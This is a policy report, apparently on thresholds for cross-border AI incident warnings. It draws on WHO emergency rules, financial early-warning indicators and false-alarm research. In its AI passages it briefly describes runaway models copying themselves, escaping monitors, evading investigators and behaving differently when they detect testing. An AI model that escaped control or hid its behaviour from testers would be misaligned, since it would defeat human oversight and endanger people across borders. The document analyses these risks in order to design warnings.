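The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 important events, a sensitivity of 95.6%, but also 80 of the 129 others. Two yes answers are therefore weak evidence of danger, since only 35% of the reported events would have mattered abroad, compared with 26% of all events in the sample. Having fewer than two is better evidence that an event is harmless, since only 2 of the 51 events that the investigator would not have reported mattered abroad.

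The investigator and the experts disagreed most often about whether an event was serious or unusual. Their answers matched in 50% of events on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues suggest defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly if WHO needs fewer false alarms. However, vague questions can cover a disease that nobody foresaw, whereas the earlier rules listed specific diseases and so did not require countries to report SARS.

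The study has some weaknesses. The investigator and the experts used versions of the same four criteria, so it measures how well someone can predict the answers, not whether those criteria are the best ones. Nearly a third of the events concerned drug-resistant infections, and only eight events came from Africa. Real officials would discard obviously minor events before applying Annex 2, so a larger share of their notices should be worth sending than in the study.

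Edelstein and colleagues think almost two false alarms for every true one is acceptable while governments send few notices. This fits the cost formula, because a confidential notice does little harm and an unreported epidemic can do a great deal. False alarms would become a problem if governments sent many more notices. An earlier official review found little evidence that governments were using Annex 2 routinely.

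### Who declares an emergency?

The WHO Director-General decides whether a reported event is a "public health emergency of international concern", so a country's notice to WHO doesn't by itself set off a global alarm. The treaty defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or fatality rate.

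The Director-General first consults the government of the affected country. If they can't agree within 48 hours, an emergency committee of outside experts advises on whether the event qualifies as an emergency. The committee should include an expert nominated by the affected country, whose government can present its case but can't postpone the meeting. The Director-General makes the final decision. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway.

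A declaration comes with recommendations on matters such as testing, border checks and treatment. Under the treaty, these are "non-binding advice", and governments have often ignored them. They expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

### Too early, too late

WHO used the same definition of an emergency in 2009, 2014 and 2020, and drew very different complaints:

| Outbreak | WHO learned of it or announced it | Emergency declared | Days between | Main complaint |
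|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | Overreaction |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Too late |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | A week late, then widely ignored |

WHO declared an emergency over the new influenza in 2009, when laboratories had confirmed fewer than 30 cases. Most infections turned out to be mild. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used fewer than a tenth of them. Critics also suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO's decisions, partly because WHO kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret.

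In 2011, an independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. There were about 18,500 confirmed deaths, but a later study estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That estimate is close to the toll of an ordinary year of influenza, although the victims were much younger.

The most expensive mistake of 2009 came from a separate WHO scale, the pandemic phases for influenza, which were based on how far a virus had spread. Some governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine as soon as WHO moved to the highest phase, which it did in June. The move therefore triggered purchases that made sense only if the disease was severe, which the phases did not measure.

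In 2014 WHO made the opposite mistake and declared an emergency over Ebola too late. By then the virus had infected about 1,700 people and killed more than 900, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. Emails that the Associated Press later obtained showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, concluded in 2015 that the delay had been unjustifiable.

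Some observers think the 2009 accusations had made WHO timid. That is plausible, but the reasons given in the emails were different, and WHO had also cut its outbreak staff.

The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split about evenly. Most of the known cases were still in China, and several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency. A week later, with more than 7,800 cases and the virus in 18 other countries, nearly all the members supported a declaration. In 2021 an independent panel led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf said WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. But the panel was more critical of the governments that waited through February to see what would happen. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the IHR at the time.

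People judged these declarations largely by how severe the outbreaks turned out to be, but the definition doesn't mention severity. The 2009 influenza clearly met the definition because a new virus was spreading between countries. Ebola met it months before August 2014, since the virus had reached Liberia by the end of March. A different threshold might have prevented one of the complaints, but only by making the other more likely. The two cases are stronger evidence for grading the response by severity than for moving the threshold.

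### More than one level of emergency

Under the IHR, an event is either an international emergency or not. In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee complained about the "restrictive and binary nature" of this system and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level, as Stocking's panel had in 2015. If officials can only declare a full emergency, they may wait until they are nearly certain.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, wanted WHO to have several levels of alert. In the scheme he described in Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*, WHO would first announce a potential emergency, then an intermediate one, then the existing kind, and finally one with pandemic potential. Governments would have more time to prepare, and WHO would be less likely to be accused of raising a false alarm, as it was in 2009. But committees would have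 to argue over where each extra level begins, and governments might learn to ignore the lower levels.

The 2024 amendments met this criticism only halfway. They added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for which a communicable disease that is already an international emergency must meet four further conditions:

- it is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
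- it is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society

All four criteria for the new level must be met, while Annex 2 requires any two of its own. The words "high risk" still let the Director-General act before hospitals are full. But the new level adds almost no treaty duties to those of an ordinary emergency, so its main use is to tell governments how serious the situation is. Negotiators also discussed an "early action alert" below the ordinary emergency but left it out. The new level would not have helped the committee in January 2020, when it hesitated to declare an emergency, but it might have helped in February, when governments were ignoring the one that had been declared.

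The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 and bind every member that didn't reject them in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty, and left WHO in January 2026. Italy and Israel also rejected them. A member that rejects an amendment remains bound by the earlier text, which has the same four questions and the same 24-hour deadline.

### Ebola again, in 2026

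An outbreak soon put the amended rules to a severe test. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa, response teams went to two districts in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo after reports that four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May 2026 a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. Uganda confirmed two cases in travellers from the Congo that day and the next.

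Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, before any committee had met. The IHR allow this when the Director-General and the affected governments agree, and the committee supported him two days later. He also ruled that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The two countries had only ten confirmed cases, but WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 8 of the first 13 samples from the Congo had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected.

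The recommendations worked partly like a graded alarm. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) rated the risk as very high for the Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere. It asked the two affected countries to screen departing travellers, and asked neighbouring countries to prepare rapid response teams. It advised the remaining countries mainly to inform travellers and be ready to test them, and WHO did not recommend that any country suspend flights.

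The quick declaration didn't stop the epidemic. In mid-August there were 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths, already making it the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). Tedros said that the virus "had a big head start". By 17 November there were more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). Uganda did much better. At the time of the committee's second meeting, the country had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

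WHO took two days from laboratory confirmation to declaration, compared with 138 days from announcement to declaration in 2014, so its deliberations can have added little to the head start. The delay came before 15 May, while people were dying of an unidentified disease. One reason may be that GeneXpert, an automated testing machine that Congolese laboratories had used in earlier Ebola outbreaks, can't detect Bundibugyo virus. The country's health minister also suggested that the early symptoms of Bundibugyo are less distinctive, so infected people stay in their communities longer before they seek care. Companies were similarly late to discover some of the year's AI incidents.

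### Applying the rules to AI

Annex 2 requires governments to report an event that "may" be an emergency, and its examples of serious events include a significant risk with few or no human cases so far. A rule for AI could likewise name events that governments must report before anyone has proved harm, such as a missing copy of a model. Experience with Annex 2 suggests that two governments using the same written criteria will often disagree about borderline events. They would need to practise together on invented cases, like those Haustein's officials judged separately, and compare their answers.

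WHO's right to follow up rumours may be even more useful for AI, because a cloud company or a security researcher might notice a runaway system before its developer does. The government that hears of it could ask the developer's government for an answer within a fixed time. However, the US–China incident channel has no neutral body like WHO, so one government would have to question the other directly, and its request could easily sound like an accusation. Three days is a reasonable deadline for a disease that takes a week to make people ill, but deadlines for AI would have to be much shorter because a software agent can copy itself in minutes.

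The biggest difference is how easily someone can check a report. On 16 May 2026 officials reported a confirmed Ebola case in Kinshasa, a city of well over ten million people more than a thousand kilometres from the outbreak. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected its statement on the day of publication. The laboratory could settle the matter because it had a patient sample and a test for the virus, and a laboratory in another country could have repeated the work.

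There is no standard test of this kind for a runaway AI system. The developer usually holds the model and most of the logs, and may not want to share either with a foreign government. Even with a copy of the model, investigators might not be able to reproduce what it did, because a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and whether it detects that it is being tested. A sample of Bundibugyo virus, by contrast, contains the same virus in Kinshasa as in Geneva, and the virus doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

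## What do financial crisis warnings show about thresholds and harmful warnings?

Economists can test a warning threshold on more than a hundred past crises, and some state how they weigh a missed crisis against a false alarm. But thresholds that had fitted the past gave contradictory results in the years before the crash of 2008. Financial warnings can also change what happens next. News that a bank is weak can ruin it, and if a government acts on a warning and prevents a crisis, the warning can look like a false alarm. The main international bodies that issue such warnings therefore tend to tell governments in private first, and some officials who could act never hear them.

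### How a crisis crosses borders

When American house prices fell in 2007, European banks that owned American mortgage debt lost money and cut their lending at home. Crises also spread through trade, because a country that sells cars to Americans loses orders in an American recession. Sometimes they spread because investors panic, as when investors pulled their money out of Indonesia and South Korea after Thailand stopped defending its currency in July 1997.

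An early-warning indicator is a statistic that tends to behave unusually before a crisis. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far a country's private debt, as a share of its annual output (GDP), is above or below its long-run trend. If debt is 165% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 15 points. The international banking rules, Basel III, use the gap as a guide to when banks should hold extra capital, starting when the gap reaches 2 points.

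The International Monetary Fund (2009) argued that the specific trigger of a financial crisis is unpredictable, so warnings should concentrate on the underlying weaknesses without which a crisis is unlikely. For example, a regulator can see that debts are dangerously high without knowing which bank will fail first.

### The signals approach

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a method that many later warning systems have copied. Each indicator has its own threshold, and crossing it counts as a signal that the country may have a currency crisis within 24 months. Economists usually set the threshold as a percentile of the indicator's own history. At the 90th percentile, for example, a signal means the reading is higher than 90% of earlier ones.

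Every month then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed. Here is an invented example with 400 months of data:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 60 | 60 |
| No signal | 40 | 240 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a false signal, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. In the example, 60 of the 300 calm months (20%) and 60 of the 100 pre-crisis months (60%) had a signal, so the ratio is 20 / 60, or 0.33. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator that gave signals at random would score 1.

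Kaminsky and colleagues wanted thresholds that balanced false signals against missed crises, but the ratio is a poor way to find that balance. Suppose they raise the threshold until the indicator signals in only 5 of the 100 pre-crisis months and 3 of the calm ones. The ratio improves to 0.2 (1% of calm months divided by 5% of pre-crisis months), although the indicator now misses 95 pre-crisis months.

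The ratio is the inverse of a signal's likelihood ratio, so a signal is most believable at the threshold where the ratio is lowest. The number of crises that arrive without a signal barely affects which threshold that is.

### Putting a number on the preference

Two economists at the European Central Bank replaced the ratio with a loss function, a formula that adds up the harm from both errors. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, studied 18 rich countries. They tried to predict booms in share and property prices that went on to do serious damage, which they defined as three years of growth totalling at least three percentage points below potential. A correct signal was one that came within the six quarters before such a boom began. Their formula is:

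loss = θ × (share of pre-boom quarters missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of other quarters with a false alarm)

The weight θ (theta) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the policymaker cares about missing a crisis compared with raising a false alarm. An indicator is useful only if using it leads to a smaller loss than ignoring it. If θ is 0.5, a central bank that never reacts misses every crisis and has a loss of 0.5.

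One of their best indicators was a global credit gap, which averages the gaps of all 18 countries. The table shows how its best threshold changes with θ:

| θ | Best threshold | Pre-boom quarters caught | False alarms in other quarters | Noise-to-signal ratio | Gain over ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95th percentile | 5% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 70th percentile | 82% | 32% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
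| 0.6 | Lower still | 88% | 41% | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The noise-to-signal ratio is best in the top row, where the indicator is useless. At the 70th percentile, the loss with equal weights is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25, half the loss from ignoring the indicator. At that threshold, the indicator gave at least one signal before or just after the start of 95% of the costly booms, compared with 15% at the 95th percentile.

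A small change in θ can also move the best threshold a long way. When Alessi and Detken raised θ from 0.2 to 0.3, the best threshold fell from the 95th percentile to the 70th. Two governments with slightly different preferences could therefore want very different alarm systems. If a policymaker strongly prefers one error to the other, no indicator helps much. At a θ of 0.8, the best of the 89 indicators Alessi and Detken tested gained only 0.07 over assuming that a costly boom was always coming.

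Although a θ of 0.5 sets equal weights, it treats one missed quarter as about six times as bad as one false alarm. This is because only about 14% of the quarters came before a costly boom, and they get as much weight as the other 86%. The ratio grows as the danger becomes rarer. With one real escape among 10,000 flagged AI events, equal weights would treat a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Governments that want to declare their preferences would do better to state how many times worse they consider a miss than a false alarm, as in the general threshold formula.

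Alessi and Detken thought that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, at least before 2008, meaning that they minded false alarms more than missed booms. A central banker who ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger, while one who misses a boom can still cut interest rates and lend to banks after the crash. The option of responding afterwards doesn't exist for an escaped AI model if nobody can clean up the damage.

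### How the thresholds did before 2008

The figures in the table overstate how well the indicator performs, because Alessi and Detken chose and scored the percentiles on the same booms, from 1979 to 2002. For a harder test, they applied the thresholds to the period from early 2005 to the third quarter of 2007, when the financial turmoil began. With θ at 0.3, the global credit gap gave a signal in 7 of the 11 quarters. A second version of the gap, which differed only in how it compared current readings with past ones, gave no signal, and neither did a global measure of the money supply.

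Both indicators that failed had scored better on the earlier booms than the one that worked, so an official in 2006 who relied on the indicator with the best track record would have seen no warning.

Gaps measured country by country did moderately well. In the earlier period, with a θ of 0.4 and a threshold tuned to each country, the domestic credit-to-GDP gap caught 61% of pre-boom quarters and gave false alarms in 23% of other quarters. Alessi and Detken also report a test in which Claudio Borio and Mathias Drehmann combined domestic credit with property prices. This indicator gave a signal in 9 of the 14 countries that had a banking crisis, broadly defined, around 2008.

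Rose and Spiegel (2009) were much more pessimistic. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, they measured how badly 107 countries had suffered in 2008, using changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates. They then checked whether more than sixty possible causes from 2006 and earlier, including house prices and bank regulation, could explain the differences. Most of the commonly cited causes had no clear link to which countries suffered. They pointed out that giving a real warning is even harder, because it must also get the timing right.

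In a companion paper, Rose and Spiegel tested whether the crisis had spread through trade with the United States or ownership of American assets. Heavily exposed countries did about as well as the rest, or slightly better. Their 2011 update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses, which earn more abroad than they spend there, seemed better protected.

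These results are compatible with the partial success of the global credit gap. Rose and Spiegel asked which countries would suffer most, and a global indicator has the same value for every country, so their method couldn't have detected its usefulness. Together the studies suggest that economists could see a dangerous build-up of debt worldwide but couldn't reliably predict where it would do damage. This is a serious limitation for a cross-border warning, because the sender has to know which countries to warn.

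Better statistics have helped somewhat. O'Brien and Wosser, in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, used data on 27 developed economies from 1980 to 2016 and found that a model combining several indicators gave more informative signals than any single one. Requiring two indicators to agree achieved less. For the euro area, with θ at 0.4, Alessi and Detken cut false alarms from 14% to 9% of quarters by requiring a second indicator to confirm the credit gap. The share of pre-boom quarters caught also fell, from 63% to 60%, and the overall gain was only 0.02. The gain was probably small because most of the indicators partly measure the same boom.

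*Signaling Crises* finds that thresholds tuned to minimise the loss function on past crises fit those crises too closely and do worse on new ones. It recommends building the policymaker's preference into the statistical model from the start instead of adjusting the threshold afterwards.

### Warnings that change what they predict

On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support to stay open. But savers heard that their bank was in trouble, and the next day they queued outside its branches from the morning and withdrew about £1 billion. The queues ended only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits.

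The news was accurate, and Northern Rock was already in difficulty because the money markets it borrowed from had dried up in August. The news then set off a run by ordinary savers. Each had a good reason to join, since deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. A warning becomes self-fulfilling when people protect themselves in ways that make the danger worse. The guarantee worked because it removed savers' reason to run, which suggests that the authorities should have had it ready before the news came out.

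A warning can also be self-defeating, meaning that it prevents the crisis it predicts. If a central bank believes a warning about a credit boom and raises interest rates, the boom may fade without a crash. Alessi and Detken note that the central banker may then face criticism for keeping money too tight, because nobody can observe the crash that didn't happen. Since warnings are meant to prevent crises, a warning system's record can look worse the better it works.

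Prevention also distorts the statistics. Suppose a system produces 100 alarms, of which 30 concern real dangers, and governments prevent 20 of those. The record will show 10 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Anyone who tuned the threshold on that record would conclude that one alarm in ten was right, when in fact three in ten were, and would probably set the threshold too high.

AI investigators have an advantage here because finding a copy of the missing model on a server confirms that the alarm was true, even if they delete the copy before it does anything. Warnings about a flaw in a model are more like financial warnings, because once every developer has fixed the flaw, nobody can tell whether a runaway system would have exploited it.

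### What the IMF keeps secret

The IMF runs an Early Warning Exercise twice a year with the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and financial regulators. The G20 governments asked for it in 2008, after the IMF had failed to highlight the weaknesses behind the financial crisis. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the exercise looks for unlikely but very damaging risks and does not try to predict when a crisis will happen.

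The results go to finance ministers and central bank governors at a closed meeting. According to the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), the secrecy lets officials speak more candidly and prevents anyone from mistaking an unlikely scenario for the IMF's main forecast. A published warning about a named country could also frighten its investors.

*The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson, 2014), a paper for the IMF's own evaluation office, describes the precautions. Each member of the committee may bring only two people, although that still puts about 80 in the room. Only a few designated speakers get the documents beforehand, and nobody takes formal minutes. Ministers were keen to attend and valued hearing their colleagues' views, but some became defensive when the discussion turned to risks, even behind closed doors.

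The drawback is that the warning often doesn't reach people who weren't at the meeting. Many senior officials told Robinson that they learned little about the exercise, sometimes even when their own minister had been there. Many senior IMF staff didn't know what was in the presentation either. Very few officials could name a policy that the exercise had influenced. In one case a central bank governor had asked his staff to look into a risk, and in another an idea from the exercise had appeared in a finance minister's speech. IMF staff believed that the meetings had changed some participants' minds, which is possible but hard to check without a record or any follow-up.

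Secrecy is only one explanation. Ministers also had little time to brief anyone during a busy week of meetings. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* argues that the exercise has fallen short partly because the two organisations haven't worked together as fully as they could.

### Europe's delayed publication

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), a body of central bankers and regulators that the EU created in 2010, can warn privately or publicly. Under its founding regulation, a simple majority of its board can issue a warning, but publishing one takes two-thirds of the votes. Before publishing a warning, the board must inform the EU's Council of member governments and the warning's recipients. The recipients may publish a reply. In an emergency, the board sends the Council a confidential warning.

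Requiring more votes for publication makes sense, because a false public alarm does more harm than a false private one. The dates on the ESRB's *Warnings* page show how long it has held warnings back in practice:

| Subject | Recipients | Adopted | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 8 member states | 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 days |
| Housing | 5 member states | 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 days |
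| Housing | 5 member states | 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 days |
| Financial system as a whole | EU and national supervisors | 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 days |
| Cyber risks from advanced AI | EU institutions and member states | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 days |

The long delays came when the ESRB named particular countries and gave them time to respond. Housing risks usually build up over years, so waiting two or three months probably did little harm. General warnings came out within two weeks, perhaps because no single government had to defend itself. The ESRB publishes warnings partly to put public pressure on governments to act, which the IMF's closed meetings can't do.

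The last entry, the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), is already a cross-border warning about AI, although it concerns a general danger rather than an incident. It says that the most advanced models can carry out complete cyberattacks by themselves. It doesn't estimate how likely this is to cause a financial crisis or set a threshold for a further warning, but the ESRB promises to reassess the risk every quarter.

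The same document describes a form of delayed publication that is closer to the problem of runaway AI. When researchers find a security flaw in software, they often give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they tell the public, so that criminals don't learn about it first. But the ESRB says that AI models can now turn a flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours, where human experts needed days or weeks. Models are also likely to find many more flaws, so an attacker may well discover the same flaw during the delay.

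### Choosing an AI threshold without past crises

A public AI warning could be self-fulfilling too. If a government announces that a particular model can escape its monitors under certain conditions, criminals who have downloaded the model will know what to try. A runaway system that can read the news might learn that investigators are looking for it and move. These are good reasons to give the first notice in confidence. The IMF's experience suggests naming in advance who must receive it, including the company that runs the servers, and the ESRB's practice suggests deciding early when to publish. As with Northern Rock, publication would do less harm if the remedy, such as a software fix, were ready by then.

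Financial risks build much more slowly, however. The global credit gap gave its first signal an average of five and a half quarters before a costly boom, so a delay of 67 days would use up only a small part of the warning time. The same delay would be too long for a warning about an escaped copy of a model.

Economists' practice of testing thresholds on past cases would also be useful, provided that the cases include harmless ones. Alessi and Detken used ten booms that did little damage as a control group. Credit helped to predict the costly booms, but nothing predicted the harmless ones better than asset prices themselves, which suggests that credit was a sign of danger rather than of booms in general. Testing a proposed threshold on the 22 AI incidents that Bouke audited could show which of them it would have missed, but not how many false alarms it would have raised. For that, companies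 would have to supply a sample of harmless events from their monitoring logs.

The biggest difference between financial and AI warnings is the number of real crises available for testing them. Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, could test their indicators on 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises. Alessi and Detken had 24 costly booms, and they point out that nobody can tune a threshold for a country that has no past cases. Governments have no comparable record of runaway AI systems that spread across borders. They could tune thresholds on near misses and invented cases, but with so few examples it would be easy to find a threshold that classified every one correctly and failed on the next.

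## Do repeated false alarms make people stop listening?

Repeated false alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, but the effect is large in some settings and hard to find in others. It is strongest in laboratory experiments where most alarms are false and participants cannot check them. Surveys of people who live with tornado warnings disagree about whether the effect occurs. Hardly anyone has studied officials who receive a few warnings a year from a foreign government, so applying the research to AI warnings requires understanding why the effect appears in some studies and not in others.

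Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and the term covers several changes in behaviour. A receiver may believe a warning less, or may believe it but act later. Carnation, a town in Washington State, lies below a dam whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again she would panic, but "would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real or not". An official who sends warnings may also hold back the next one after an embarrassing false alarm, and studies of receivers can't detect that.

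### Shocks, chemical plants and road salt

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early laboratory work, which he collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and measured how strongly they reacted to a second, similar threat. They were less afraid the second time. In some experiments the warning had three stages, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began. If officials behave similarly, the credibility of the first message matters more than anything a sender adds later.

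In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) asked 256 people to run a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers as faulty while the participants worked on other tasks. The 56 participants in the first experiment had no way to check whether an alarm was true. They ended up responding to about 16% of alarms when only 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or more were true.

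Much of this was good judgement. A wrong response lost as many points as a right one earned, so the cost formula gives a threshold of 50%, and the best strategy was to ignore alarms that were usually false. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. The same strategy would be bad for warnings about runaway AI systems, where a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm.

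In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against other data, which took some time away from their other work. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort, though adding another task changed how people used the checks.

False alarms can also be a sign that the threshold is right. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer advised the students, using a different threshold for each group. The table uses results for 354 students from LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which describes the experiment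 in full. It combines groups that saw the chance of a freeze with groups that didn't. A compliance score of 1 means that students acted as if they had received no advice.

| Threshold for advising salt | Share of salting advice that was a false alarm | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

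Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance fell at the 40% threshold, perhaps because the computer missed more freezes there. At the most profitable threshold, nearly two-thirds of the advice to salt was still wrong. The range tested was narrow, however, and an AI channel that sends early notices could have a much higher share of false alarms than any of these groups saw.

### Tornado warnings

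About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. The share varies from place to place, which gives researchers a natural experiment.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that proved false. Other things being equal, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. This is the best evidence that the cry-wolf effect increases deaths. But the study had no data on how people responded to warnings, so some other difference between regions might explain part of the result.

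*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 residents, conducted within weeks of 17 severe weather events. Where the local false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents had little idea of the ratio. On a scale of one to ten, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as one or two, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Residents' own estimates did not predict whether they took protective action.

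The true ratio appears to affect even people who don't know it, which is odd. Residents may learn from experience without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some way that the study didn't measure. The study covered only one county or locality per event, so the sample for testing the effect of the true ratio is much smaller than 804. Only 11% of the households approached took part, and nearly a third of the respondents were over 65.

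A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter, perhaps because those who pay attention to warnings notice more of the false ones. Trainor and colleagues note that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods also mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

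The casualty data and the surveys could both be right if the effect is modest. A small fall in the number of people who shelter would be hard to detect in a survey but could still noticeably increase deaths over two decades.

### Was it a false alarm at all?

People in laboratory experiments learn whether an alarm was true from a buzzer or the next night's temperature, but people in the field usually have to work it out. Trainor and colleagues note that no system exists for telling the American public that a tornado warning was false, or why. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. A few in the second group thought that forecasters had lied to them.

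A forecaster who sees strong rotation on the radar should warn people even if no tornado touches down. When a storm turned away from Louisiana after officials had begun emergency measures, a spokesman said that "the threat was real" when they had to act, according to an article posted by the University of Washington. Hawaii's emergency agency, by contrast, sent a missile alert by mistake in 2018, when there was no threat. A simple tally of warnings and disasters counts both cases as false alarms, but only the Hawaiian alert shows that the sender was careless.

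People also mistake near misses for false alarms, as PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) warns. Suppose an American company loses control of a copy of its model, Washington warns Beijing, and the company deletes the copy an hour later. The warning was true, but if Washington never reports how the incident ended, officials in Beijing see only a warning followed by nothing. The opposite mistake is possible too, since a sender could describe every false alarm as a near miss.

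Studies also differ in how much effort a warning demands. Going down to a basement for half an hour is much easier than leaving home for three days, and someone who has spent a night in a shelter for nothing has more reason to hesitate next time. Even so, field research that LeClerc reviews suggests that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again.

### Nurses with 820 alarms a day

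Hospitals have the worst problem with the number of alarms. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). More than 80% require no treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) similarly puts the share of useful alarms below 23%. Staff who hear so many alarms can become desensitised and respond late, inadequately or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue.

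*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured how intensive care nurses responded to alarms. They dealt effectively with 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards. Their other responses included silencing an alarm without investigating it. Poor responses to alarms can be fatal. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related patient deaths that the US Food and Drug Administration had reported.

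These figures don't show that nurses have stopped believing the machines. Many of the alarms are accurate, for example when a patient's oxygen level drops briefly and recovers by itself. But nurses also have other patients, and a nurse who hears an alarm every two minutes can't investigate each one properly even if she believes them all. Part of the risk for an AI channel is therefore the number of alerts. If companies' monitoring systems forwarded every alert automatically, duty officers could soon have too many to investigate properly. An office that receives 100 notices a year gets about two a week, a workload closer to a claims department's than to an intensive care ward's.

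### Three false alarms from the same sender

A receiver who loses some trust after a false alarm isn't necessarily being unreasonable. Bayes' rule shows how much trust it should lose.

Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a foreign sender is careful and a 20% chance that it is careless. Half of a careful sender's warnings are true, but only 5% of a careless sender's are. Before any warning arrives, the chance that the first one will be true is:

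0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%

Now the sender raises three false alarms in a row. A careful sender would do that with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and a careless one with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. The receiver's updated trust, meaning the probability that the sender is careful, is:

(0.8 × 0.125) / (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.857) = 37%

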